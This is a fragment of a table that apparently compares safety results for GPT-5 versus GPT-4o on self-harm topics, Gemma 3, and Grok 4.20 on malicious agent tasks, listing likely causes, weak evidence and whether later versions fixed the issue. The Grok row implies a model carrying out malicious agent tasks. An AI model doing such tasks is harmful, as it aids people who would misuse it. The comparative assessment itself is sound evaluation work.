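| GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o, self-harm and related topics | Unknown | Training, refusal policy or both | Weak: the models differ in many ways | Partly, in the October 2025 update |
| Gemma 3 | Unknown | Unknown | Weak | Yes, in Gemma 4 |
| Grok 4.20, malicious agent tasks | Unknown | Prompt, weights or both | Weak | Unknown, as xAI has published no later score |
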